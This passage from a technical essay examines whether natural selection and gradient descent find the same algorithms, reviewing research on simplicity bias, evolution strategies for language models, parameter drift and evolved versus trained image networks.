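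Repeated runs of each search also give an upper limit on how often two different searches can agree. The limit is the geometric mean of the rates at which each search repeats its own result. If one search repeats its result 1% of the time and the other 4% of the time, they match each other at most 2% of the time. A search that rarely repeats itself will therefore rarely match another search, unless the other is very consistent.

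### Many general algorithms or few

Two searches can produce the same abilities without finding the same algorithm, as long as each finds a general one. A larger number of general algorithms makes it more likely that both searches will find one, but less likely that they will find the same one.

Suppose two searches each try 1,000 algorithms at random from a space of a million. If only one algorithm is general, each search has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and the chance that both do is one in a million. If both succeed, they must have found the same algorithm. If 10,000 algorithms are general, both searches are almost certain to find one, but the chance that they find the same one is only 1 in 10,000. Real searches don't pick algorithms at random, and a shared bias would raise the chance that they find the same one. Still, a larger number of general algorithms makes convergence of ability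 more likely and, when both searches succeed, convergence of mechanism less likely.

Shulman and Bostrom examine the argument that AI must be feasible because evolution produced human intelligence. They treat one version as the claim that it isn't too hard to search the space of algorithms and find one that gives human-level intelligence on practical hardware. They describe two possibilities. Under *Non-hard Intelligence*, there are many simple and easily found algorithms for intelligence, a smooth series of improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. Under *Hard Intelligence*, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth series of improvements leads to them, and evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Human existence is consistent with both, because only planets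 where evolution produced such intelligence have observers like us.

Each scenario combines a claim about how many general algorithms there are with a claim about whether small improvements lead to them. The two claims could vary independently, which gives four cases.

| | Small improvements lead to general algorithms | Small improvements do not lead there |
|---|---|---|
| Many general algorithms | Both searches succeed, probably with different algorithms (Non-hard Intelligence) | Success takes luck, and two lucky searches probably find different algorithms |
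| Few general algorithms | Both searches succeed, probably with the same algorithm | Success takes extraordinary luck, and two lucky searches probably find the same algorithm (Hard Intelligence) |

Yudkowsky's simple core of intelligence belongs at the bottom left, and tailcalled's accumulation of little tricks at the top left.

Whether a path is smooth also depends on the steps a search can take. A mutation can duplicate a whole gene, while gradient descent shifts billions of parameters by tiny amounts at once. A solution might be easy for one method to reach and nearly impossible for the other. So Shulman and Bostrom's argument from evolution to AI needs the extra premise that a problem evolution could solve without extraordinary luck is not extremely difficult for engineers. They point out that this premise needs support from outside the evolutionary argument.

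The number of different mechanisms also depends on what counts as a difference. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies abstract machines that receive actions, produce outputs and keep track of the past in a hidden state. One simple example alternates between outputting 0 and 1 while the user chooses "continue", and pauses when the user chooses "stay". It needs two states. A wasteful version does the same job with four, but merging its duplicate states gives the two-state machine, so in this sense the two machines share a mechanism.

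Merging the states of such machines does not always produce a single smallest form. Cifuentes proved that some behaviours have implementations with no common structure, even allowing for some error. But *predictive* machines, whose next state follows from the last state, action and output, all reduce to one smallest form if they behave identically. Under mild conditions, those that behave almost identically reduce to almost the same form. The same is true of machines whose states are points in a space and change by linear operations, provided the space needs only finitely many dimensions. Experiments have found signs of predictive machines inside trained networks. If brains also contain them, which is much less clear, many algorithms might reduce to a few mechanisms.

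### Simplicity bias in evolution

Natural selection can only choose among the variants that mutation supplies, and mutation supplies some far more often than others. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) uses the image of monkeys at typewriters to explain why simple forms should be common. With 50 keys, a monkey has about one chance in 10¹⁶⁹⁹ of typing a particular string of 1,000 characters, such as "01" repeated 500 times. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, 21 characters are enough to print that string. The chance of typing those 21 characters is about 1 in 5 × 10³⁵, which is far higher. DNA is also more like a program than a picture, because cells follow it to build molecules and bodies.

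The mathematical version puts a ceiling on how common a complex form can be:

P(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*x*) − *b*)

P(*x*) is the chance that a random genome produces the form *x*, *K*(*x*) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of *x*, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the system. Each extra bit of description lowers the upper limit on P(*x*) by the same factor. The limit applies when there are many more genomes than forms and the rules that turn genomes into forms are fairly simple.

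Johnston and colleagues tested the idea by simulating the evolution of square tiles that stick together into shapes. The genome specified the tiles and which sides attract each other. All 13,079,255 possible shapes with exactly 16 tiles shared the highest fitness. Only 17 of them, about one in a million, look the same after a quarter turn, but those 17 made up about 30% of the outcomes. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles, but not why so many were symmetrical, since symmetry brought no advantage.

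These figures also give a minimum for the agreement formula. The 30% contributes least if it is spread evenly over the 17 shapes, and even then about one pair of runs in 190 would end at the same shape. If all possible shapes were equally likely, one pair in 13 million would.

Natural molecules show a similar pattern. Proteins often join into larger complexes, and the six-part complexes in a database of 34,287 were much more symmetrical than the full set of ways to join six parts. For natural RNA molecules 30 letters long, the frequency of each folding pattern correlated at 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. For molecules of 100 letters, sorted into broader classes of shape, the correlation was 0.92. Johnston and colleagues also varied the 156 parameters of a mathematical model of cell division in yeast. Of all the behaviours the model produced, that of real yeast was the simplest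 and the most common.

A strong enough bias in which forms mutation produces can even outweigh selection. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* mentions computer simulations in which a less fit form takes over a population because mutation produces it much more often than fitter ones.

All this evidence comes from molecules and models. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching computer drawings that imitate the growth of a body, but says that clear evidence will be harder to get for the development of real animals. Nobody has measured the bias for brains. The evidence supports the view that evolution does not sample the space of possible forms evenly and is likely to end up at simple ones.

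Simplicity can also come from the problem. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that the best solution is often simple because the physical laws that define the problem are simple, and that the best solutions to different problems can coincide. A sphere, for instance, has the smallest surface area for its volume, so it is the best shape both for retaining heat and for minimizing the skin needed to cover a body. Such simplicity would help any two searches reach similar solutions, whatever their biases, as long as their problems were similar.

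### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied the rules on seven switches in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They used a small network with seven inputs, two layers of 40 units and one output, which can compute almost all of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ rules. They gave the untrained network random parameters up to 10 billion times and counted how often each rule came up. If every rule had been equally likely, the chance of seeing any rule twice would have been about 1 in 7 billion billion.

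Some rules came up again and again. The probability of the *r*th most common rule was close to

1 / (88.7 × *r*)

so the most common rule appeared about 1% of the time, the second half as often, and the third a third as often. The common rules were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten the list of their 128 answers a great deal. If the pattern continues through all the rules, which no sample could confirm, their probabilities cover about 39 powers of ten. The agreement formula then gives

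(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) / 88.7² ≈ 1.645 / 7,868 ≈ 1/4,800

So two random networks compute the same rule in about one of every 4,800 pairs. If every rule were equally likely, they would match in one of every 3.4 × 10³⁸. Much of this agreement is of little use, because a random network tends to give the same answer to every input. The networks also agree only in what they compute, not necessarily in how they compute it, since many parameter settings produce the same rule.

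The bias matters more once a network has to fit some data. If the correct answers are fixed for 64 of the 128 settings, 2⁶⁴ rules (about 18 billion billion) still fit. Nearly all of them do badly on the other 64 settings, so counting alone would lead us to expect a trained network to do badly too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. When the correct rule was simple, ordinary networks did well on the settings they had not seen. A learner that picked uniformly at random among the rules that fit did no better than chance. All the learners did badly when the correct rule was very complex, as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest.

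Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias toward simple rules. They started one type of network from more widely spread random parameters, which makes complex rules more common. These networks generalized much worse on simple rules than networks with the stronger bias, although gradient descent trained both to fit the data perfectly. This is better evidence that the bias helps generalization than a correlation would be, because the experimenters changed the bias themselves.

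The same experiment shows that size does matter in one respect: a search needs a bias toward simple rules strong enough to offset the number of complex rules in its space. The number of rules whose shortest description is *K* bits long grows as 2ᴷ, so there are about 1,000 times as many rules at 20 bits as at 10. If each 20-bit rule is 1,000 times less likely than each 10-bit rule, the two groups come up equally often. If each is only 32 times less likely, the 20-bit rules come up 32 times as often as a group, even though each one is still less likely than any 10-bit rule. In the networks with the weaker bias, the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but complex rules were so numerous that this bias was still too weak.

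### Architecture or gradient descent?

These random networks were never trained, so their bias comes from the architecture, the way the network combines its parameters. If the architecture also determines what training finds, different ways of training the same network should give similar results. But if gradient descent adds a strong bias of its own, a different training method might find something else.

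In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) directly compared gradient descent with random sampling of parameters. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks by gradient descent until each network labelled all the training data correctly, then recorded how it labelled a set of test examples. They also estimated how often random parameters that fitted the training data would produce the same test labels. The tasks included recognising handwritten digits and judging whether film reviews were favourable. Over a wide range of probabilities, the labellings that gradient descent found often were those that random sampling would find often. Smaller differences remained, depending on the details of training.

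The estimate of random sampling relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. A more direct method is *guess and check*, which draws random parameters repeatedly and keeps the first network that gets every training example right. This quickly becomes impractical as examples are added, because a random rule fits 32 yes-or-no examples with a probability of 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tried it with up to 32 examples and found that the networks did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent. Making the networks wider improved the results of gradient descent but not those of guess and check.

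Theoretical results are mixed too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified problem in which a network has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. It proves that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a random network that ignores the data, but gets better as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well in both cases in the paper's experiments. So there is no general answer to whether the architecture or the search matters more, even for a problem this simple.

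Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They restricted each parameter to +1 or −1. Their basic network had 75,958 parameters, which allows about 10²²⁸⁶⁶ different networks. They could not check them all, so they used a technique from statistical physics to estimate how many of the networks that fitted the training examples reached each level of accuracy on new examples. The results for handwritten digits were as follows.

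| Training examples | Typical network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Gradient descent finds networks that are much more accurate than a typical network that fits the same examples when there are few of them, but the difference shrinks as examples are added. The trend was similar for pictures of clothing, though on digits one deeper network had a larger gap with 600 examples than with 300. These networks are tiny by current standards, and two networks with equal accuracy could still make different mistakes. But the result makes sense, because each additional example rules out some of the solutions on which two searches could differ.

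Scherlis and Belrose provide some indirect evidence that the architecture matters. They found that networks that fit their training data but generalize badly occupy smaller regions of parameter space than networks that generalize well, so a search would be less likely to land on them. But they doubt that real training samples networks exactly in proportion to the volume of these regions.

A strong influence of the architecture makes convergence more likely if evolution and machine learning search the same kind of network, but brains and transformers are different kinds. Both may favour simple solutions, as the formula for the ceiling suggests, but a solution that is simple for one may be complicated for the other. For instance, a convolutional network can detect the same edge anywhere in an image with one small set of parameters, while a network without that design needs a separate copy of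 them for each position.

### Solutions around a trained network

Random search is hopeless from a random starting point, but it can work surprisingly well after training. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) took language models pretrained to predict text, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and made small random changes to all the parameters at once. They measured what share of the changed models did better than the original on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The share rose steadily with model size. Small models had very few improvements nearby, while large ones were surrounded by a dense set of them, which the paper calls a thicket.

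They turned this into a training method. One version makes 5,000 random changes to a model, tests each changed model on the task, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, the method usually matched or beat standard reinforcement learning and evolution strategies given the same computing power for training. Some of the gains came from better reasoning and some only from putting answers in the right format. The vote also means that each answer takes about 50 times as much computing power. Even so, the results suggest that once a search has reached a region with many good solutions, the choice of search method matters much less.

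The improved models were mostly specialists. For example, a change that made a model better at mathematics often made it worse at chemistry, and this effect was stronger in larger models. Two random searches could therefore find models with similar scores on one task but different parameters and different effects on other tasks. This fits the pattern in which having many possible solutions makes abilities converge but makes everything else less likely to converge.

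The thicket does not exist for every task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on 18 models with 300 random changes at each of several sizes. For 12 of the 18 models, at least one change improved performance on school mathematics problems. No change improved any model on the three behaviours that only a narrow range of parameters could produce.

More importantly, gradient descent had already found the thicket, which is the hard part. Gan and Isola showed this with a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. When they randomly changed an untrained network, none of the results came close to continuing a straight line. When they first trained the network on a mixture of lines, waves and other curves, some of the changed versions continued the line well. A network trained only on straight lines was already so good that random changes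 could not improve it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether evolution and gradient descent would find the same region in the first place, but they suggest that after varied training, random changes to a network can easily produce many different abilities.

### Short programs and fast ones

The two searches may also favour different kinds of simplicity, because a short program can take an extremely long time to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting cards shuffles them until they happen to be in order. With 20 cards, this takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average, which is 77 years at a billion shuffles a second. A slightly longer program, which picks up the cards one at a time and slides each into its place, needs at most 190 comparisons.

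Gradient descent puts little pressure on a network to implement the shortest program. Before training begins, engineers decide how many parameters the network has and how many operations it can perform in one pass. Training then adjusts the parameters to give the best answers within those limits. A shorter program saves no space, because the number of parameters is fixed, but a slower one uses operations that could have gone towards a better answer.

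The size of the space of algorithms affects whether a network will learn to plan by simulating many possible actions and choosing the best. Such a planner can have a very short description, because it works out what to do instead of storing it. But it uses most of its operations on actions it then rejects. A large collection of rules of thumb may give better answers in the same number of steps, and a network with billions of parameters can store one.

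Natural selection is under more pressure than machine learning to find short descriptions, because the genome is small and random mutation finds short recipes more easily. It also has more time to run them, since a human genome has about twenty years to produce an adult mind. Animals still have to make some decisions quickly, because one that considered every possible escape route would be caught before it chose one. The pressure for shortness applies to the genome, so an adult brain may still use as many learned rules of thumb as a network does.

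None of this conflicts with the evidence that networks favour simple functions. The experiments measured how much a compression program could shorten a list of answers, which is different from the length of the shortest program that could produce them. For example, a short program can print the digits of pi, but ordinary compression software detects no pattern in them, and a network with a fixed number of steps would more easily learn a repeating pattern.

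If the biases do differ, they reduce convergence of mechanism, as the agreement formula can illustrate. All general algorithms could be sorted into two families, compact and bulky. If both searches find a compact one 80% of the time, they end up in the same family with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If selection finds a compact one 80% of the time and gradient descent finds a bulky one 80% of the time, the probability falls to 32%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

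The argument against short programs is strongest for a network that must answer immediately. But even such a network may do best by searching in a random maze, where no rule of thumb helps. Some ways of narrowing a search work on many problems, so planning takes less computation than it seems to. Models that write out their reasoning can also take more steps on harder problems, so training is less likely to steer them away from planning.

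## Whether mutation and selection find what gradient descent finds

An experimenter can test whether the search method matters by training one copy of an artificial network with gradient descent, evolving another copy on the same task by random mutation and selection, and seeing whether the two end up alike. If they do, natural selection's lack of a gradient is a poor reason to expect it to produce a different kind of mind. Comparing brains with transformers cannot isolate the effect of the search method, because they differ in so many other ways.

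### Random mutations that add up to a gradient

For the simplest kind of evolution, one can work out the answer on paper. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single network that changes by trial and error. Each round goes as follows:

1. Add a small random number to every parameter. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*.
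2. Measure Δ*U*, the resulting change in the network's cost.
3. If the cost has not risen, keep the mutation. If it has, keep the mutation with probability e^(−*β*Δ*U*) and otherwise undo it.

The constant *β* sets how strict selection is. At 0 every mutation survives, and at infinity only those that don't raise the cost.

Take the model with a single parameter *w* and the cost (*w* − 3)², starting at *w* = 0, and let *β* be 1 and *σ* be 0.01. A mutation of +0.01 lowers the cost by about 0.06, so it always survives. A mutation of −0.01 raises the cost by about 0.06, so it survives with probability e^(−0.06), or about 94%. The two are equally common, and their average effect on *w* is

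(0.01 − 0.94 × 0.01) / 2 = 0.0003

The slope at 0 is −6, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00005 would take the same step.

The general derivation runs along the same lines. If every mutation survived, the average movement would be zero, because opposite mutations cancel. Selection removes some of the uphill ones. For small mutations, the share it removes is close to *β*Δ*U*, and Δ*U* is close to the gradient multiplied by the mutation. Only half of all mutations go uphill, which is where a factor of ½ comes from. The average change per round is then

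−(*βσ*²/2) × gradient

The average movement is gradient descent with learning rate *βσ*²/2. Each round also adds random noise with variance *σ*² to each parameter. Under the strictest selection, with *β* infinite, the average movement still points straight downhill, but its length is about 0.4*σ* however steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the formulas on a network with 90 parameters that learned to draw a sine curve, and on a deeper one with 7,489. They averaged 1,000 runs of mutation for the small network and 100 for the deep one. The averages followed gradient descent closely, almost parameter by parameter, and the match improved as the mutations got smaller. With larger mutations, the process was no longer gradient descent, though it could still learn. Whitelam and colleagues conclude that the two methods produce the same networks where the correspondence holds, so the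 networks will do equally well on new data.

That conclusion fits the average of many runs better than it fits any single run. In the example with *w*, the noise in one round is about 0.01, more than 30 times the average step. If the cost function has several valleys, separate runs can settle in different ones, and the average of their parameters, a network that evolution never produces, may lie on a ridge between them.

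Noise also matters more as networks grow. The formulas imply that, under the strictest selection, a network with *N* parameters moves farther randomly than downhill for roughly the first π*N* rounds, if the downhill direction stays the same. That is about 23,500 rounds for the deep network in the experiment and nearly 13 billion for a model with 4 billion parameters. A network can improve long before then if the random movement does no harm.

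### From one network to natural selection

The same reasoning works for a simple model of natural selection. Suppose an organism whose genome is a list of continuous numbers divides into an exact copy and a slightly mutated one. Only one of the two survives, and the fitter is more likely to. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, the average surviving mutation points in the direction in which fitness increases fastest. The result also holds for a population in which each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next appears, and for one in which individuals exchange genes so freely that each mutation spreads or dies out according to its own effect on fitness. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, also use a limit of this kind to relate evolutionary algorithms to gradient descent.

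These assumptions leave out a good deal of biology. They hold fitness fixed, but a hawk's fitness depends on how fast its prey has become. In that respect, evolution is more like AlphaZero playing against itself than like ordinary training. The assumptions also rule out new species, and they don't account for the fact that real mutations change discrete letters of DNA and favour some forms over others.

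Gradient descent and mutation are also random in different ways. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Suppose two parameters matter only for images of the digit 3. A batch that happens to contain many 3s makes gradient descent move both parameters together, whereas random mutations move them independently.

The equivalence is also less informative than it sounds. When a search makes tiny changes in all directions and compares the scores, the directions differ only in the slope of the score, so nearly any such search will follow the slope on average. Engineers have dozens of training methods that follow the slope in some form, but they don't treat them as interchangeable, because the methods differ in speed and sometimes in the solutions they find.

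The most serious omission from these models is development. They treat a mutation as a direct change to the mind, but a real mutation changes a gene, which alters how a brain grows, and that brain then learns for years. The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, and the best small change to a genome need not produce anything like the best small change to those connections. The mathematics therefore removes one reason to expect evolution and gradient descent to produce different minds, namely evolution's lack of a gradient, but it doesn't address the reasons that come from genes, bodies and ways of life.

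### Evolving a language model that already works

To evolve larger networks, researchers mostly use evolution strategies. The program makes *N* copies of a model, adds different random numbers to the parameters of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then shifts the original towards the copies that did well:

new parameters = old parameters + *α* × average of (score × random change)

The method first rescales the scores so that they average zero, so a copy with a poor score pushes the model away from that copy's changes. It then discards all the copies and starts again, so each population lasts one round and leaves one descendant, unlike a population of moths.

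*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to change every parameter in language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. People had assumed that the method could not work for models with billions. The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, it can use 100, 50, 6 and 3 to make 950, as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A population of 30 was enough, although earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks a thousand times smaller.

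They compared the results with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses gradients. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. One model with 3 billion parameters solved 10.0% of the problems before training, 60.5% after evolution strategies, and 32.5% after the better of two versions of GRPO.

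*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking. GRPO beat evolution strategies in seven of eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points. The largest gap was for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown, where GRPO reached 37.6% and evolution strategies 15.2%. For the same model, Qiu and colleagues had reported 16.8% for evolution strategies and no more than 14.5% for GRPO. The two scores for evolution strategies are close, but the two for GRPO are far apart, so the winner seems to depend on how well the experimenters set up the gradient method.

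In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) examined the parameters as well as the scores. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by both methods on four tasks, using 200 training examples per task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 rounds | Evolution strategies, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
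| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

They also trained the model on the four tasks one after another, with 100 rounds of evolution strategies for each, and measured how far its parameters had moved. Evolution strategies had moved the model 87 times as far as GRPO after the first task, and 91 to 107 times as far at the later stages. GRPO left about 88% of the parameters practically unchanged, while evolution strategies left about 4%. The two sets of changes were almost exactly at right angles, so knowing how one method had changed the model would barely help you predict how the other had.

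Yet the two solutions were connected. Hoy and colleagues mixed the parameters of the two trained models in different proportions, such as half and half, and tested the mixtures. The mixtures' accuracy stayed close to that of the two originals or rose above it. If the models had been in separate valleys, the mixtures should have done badly.

### Mostly a random walk

Such different changes can do the same job because most changes to a large model don't affect performance on any particular task. Each update averages over only 30 copies, so it contains a little useful signal and a lot of noise. Later rounds correct the resulting errors in parameters that matter to the task, but errors in the other parameters accumulate as a random walk, with each step in a random direction.

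For a pure random walk, Hoy and colleagues derive

expected squared distance = *α*²*Td* / *N*

where *T* is the number of rounds, *d* the number of parameters and *N* the population. In their experiment *α* was 0.00075, *N* was 30 and *d* about 4 billion. For 100 rounds this gives a distance of 86.6, and the measured distance was 87.3. For all four tasks, or 400 rounds, it gives 173.2, and the measured distance was 173.0. A model whose copies had been scored by coin tosses would have travelled almost exactly as far. Another of their formulas, for a cost that slopes evenly, implies that at most eight billionths of the squared length of each update lies along the gradient.

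This explains the right angles, since a random direction in a space of 4 billion dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. It also explains the successful mixtures, because the two models differ mainly in ways that don't affect the task. Biologists have seen similar drift in nature, and Hoy and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the evolution of an influenza virus resembled a random walk.

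A change that has no effect on arithmetic may still affect other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a short text. With evolution strategies, Countdown performance was close to its peak after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score held steady.

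Forgetting was less one-sided in Hoy and colleagues' experiment. After all four tasks, the evolved model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen slightly to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, though, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. The evolved model also improved at chemistry, from 63% to about 69%, before its chemistry training began. When Hoy and colleagues ran evolution strategies for 300 rounds per task instead of 100, the evolved model lost much more of what it had learned from earlier tasks.

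Two searches can reach the same score on the task they both reward but leave a model with different abilities on other tasks. Natural selection partly avoids this because it acts on the whole animal. A mutation that helps a mouse dodge owls but makes it forget where to find water will not spread. The experiments scored one narrow task at a time, which leaves unusually many parameters free to drift, and a broader score would leave fewer.

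A more basic limitation is that all these runs began with a model that gradient descent had already trained on a vast amount of text. Gan and Isola found that large pretrained models have many improved versions close by, which is probably why 30 randomly altered copies are enough to find one. The experiments therefore compare two ways of further training a model that gradient descent built, and they don't show whether evolution would have built anything similar.

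### Evolving a language model from nothing

Few researchers have tried to evolve a language model from random parameters, and the clearest success is small. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) found a way to make and test randomly altered copies of a model with much less computation. This allowed a population of up to 1,048,576, compared with at most 1,440 in an earlier landmark study. They then trained a language model that computes only with small whole numbers. Ordinary gradient descent has trouble with such a model because the model's output changes in jumps, but evolution strategies only require comparing how well the copies do.

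The evolved model reached 3.40 bits per byte, which is the average amount of information still needed to identify the next character of text, given the model's prediction. Lower is better, and guessing at random would score 8. A transformer trained by gradient descent reached 3.58, but the comparison isn't fair because the two networks have different architectures and handle numbers differently. Both are also very weak, since current large language models score below 1. The result does show that evolution strategies can start learning language from scratch.

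Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch required large populations, and they consider methods that compare only two copies at a time unsuitable for it. By contrast, 30 copies were enough for a pretrained model.

In *EA4LLM*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a more ambitious result, evolving models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from the pretraining stage with a population of only 30. The evidence is thin. The training text was at most 10,000 lines, the results are curves of falling loss, and the paper doesn't compare the evolved models' quality with that of a model trained by gradient descent. It also lists a pretrained model's parameters among the algorithm's inputs. If the runs did start from such a model, they belong with the experiments on improving models that are already trained.

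A larger population should also bring the two methods closer together. By the random-walk formula, using a million copies instead of 30, with the same step size, would have reduced the evolved Qwen model's drift over 100 rounds from 87 to about 0.5, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. Nobody has run the million-copy experiment, but the calculation suggests that the hundredfold difference in distance came mostly from the small, noisy population rather than from evolution as such.

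Theory supports the same conclusion. Sarkar and colleagues proved that for a broad class of tasks, including some where the score changes in jumps, the update from evolution strategies approaches the true gradient as a network grows, provided the mutations shrink faster than 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters. A network with 100 times as many parameters therefore needs mutations more than ten times smaller. If the mutations shrink more slowly, the update can diverge.

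Evolution strategies estimate a gradient by scoring altered copies of a model, which is extremely wasteful. Liu and colleagues estimate that a full gradient step takes two to three times as much computation as running the model. With little more computation than evolution strategies need to score two copies, gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every parameter. This is a strong reason to expect the methods to differ in speed, but a much weaker reason to expect them to differ in what they eventually find.

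### Comparing what happens inside

None of these experiments examined how the evolved models work internally. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2025) did so for smaller networks that label photographs and handwritten digits. Its method combines evolution with gradient descent, and the evolutionary search changes representations instead of parameters. For each training image, the search starts with 240 variants of the activity in one layer of an untrained network. It passes each variant through the remaining layers, keeps the 20 that come closest to producing the right label, and makes new variants from them by averaging pairs and adding noise. After hundreds of generations, it moves on to the next layer. When the search ends, gradient descent trains a network to reproduce the evolved activity.

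The networks trained this way labelled new images almost as accurately as ordinary networks. They scored 88.3% against 89.1% on a standard set of photographs in ten categories, and 61.6% against 62.3% on a harder set with 100 categories. When the training for both methods also included shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, the best version of the hybrid scored 1.0 percentage point lower than the ordinary networks on the first set and 2.6 points lower on the second.

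Vegesna and Dahal compared activity inside the ordinary networks with the evolved representations, using cosine distance, which is 0 when two patterns match and 1 when they are unrelated. The distance stayed close to 1 in every layer they checked. But the measure compares units by position, the first with the first and the second with the second, so two networks that had learned the same features in a different order could also come out as unrelated.

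A second comparison avoids that problem by measuring how similarly each network represents different images. It also found a difference, with the networks trained on evolved targets separating the categories more distinctly in the first layer. Independent runs of the evolutionary search also kept finding new representations, so they often differed from one another, which limits how often the search could match any other method.

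Because the experiment relied partly on gradient descent, it tests evolution only indirectly. But its result fits the pattern in the random-walk results, where ability converges but much of what produces it doesn't.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A vivid comparison comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor picked one or more of 15 images as parents, and the program produced 15 mutated offspring. A small neural network drew each image by taking the position of each point and its distance from the centre, and returning the point's colour. An algorithm called NEAT mutated the networks by changing the strengths of their connections and occasionally adding new units and connections. Most possible networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of recognisable images, including a butterfly, an apple and a skull.

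Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rearranged the network that draws the skull into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers but random starting parameters, to reproduce the picture. The two skulls are effectively identical. Each hidden unit also has a value at every point in the picture, so one can draw those values as an image and see how each network builds the skull.

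In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Particular units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network trained by gradient descent has irregular patterns and in effect draws each side separately, with the two halves becoming symmetric only in the final layer.

The difference matters more when someone changes the networks. Kumar and colleagues varied one parameter at a time. In the evolved network, one parameter opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, every parameter they varied distorted the picture in ways that made no sense as changes to a face. They call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation, because it stores each regularity once and keeps separate features separate. They call the other network's organisation a fractured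 entangled representation. They found similar results with two more Picbreeder images, and when they used gradient descent on networks with a more standard type of unit.

The two searches also had different objectives, so the comparison doesn't establish that evolution finds deeper solutions than gradient descent. Gradient descent had to reproduce one particular skull, while Picbreeder's visitors followed whatever looked interesting, without setting out to breed that skull. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a face, so its network already had symmetry built in when the skull appeared.

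Kumar and colleagues recognise this problem and mention evidence on it. In 2011 Woolley and Stanley had set NEAT the task of reproducing Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing along the way. It produced much more bloated networks than the originals, with extra units and connections, which suggests that they were fractured too. Together the results fill three of four possible cases:

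| | One fixed target | No fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Bloated networks | Well-organised networks |
| Gradient descent | Patchwork networks | No established method |

The first column is the fairer test of the search itself, and the two methods look alike there, as far as one can tell from network size. The top row suggests that the objective makes a large difference. Kumar and colleagues think the open-ended search may matter more than the choice between NEAT and gradient descent, and they expect evolution with a single fixed goal to produce fractured networks too.

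Other differences could have contributed. NEAT starts with tiny networks and adds to them, which favours finding the basic layout first, while the networks trained by gradient descent had all their layers from the beginning. People also like symmetry, which may have influenced the images they selected. Visitors who bred from a well-organised network got plausible new faces, while those who bred from a fractured one got smears, so well-organised lines were more likely to continue. Training a network only to match one finished picture does not reward it for what its descendants might look like.

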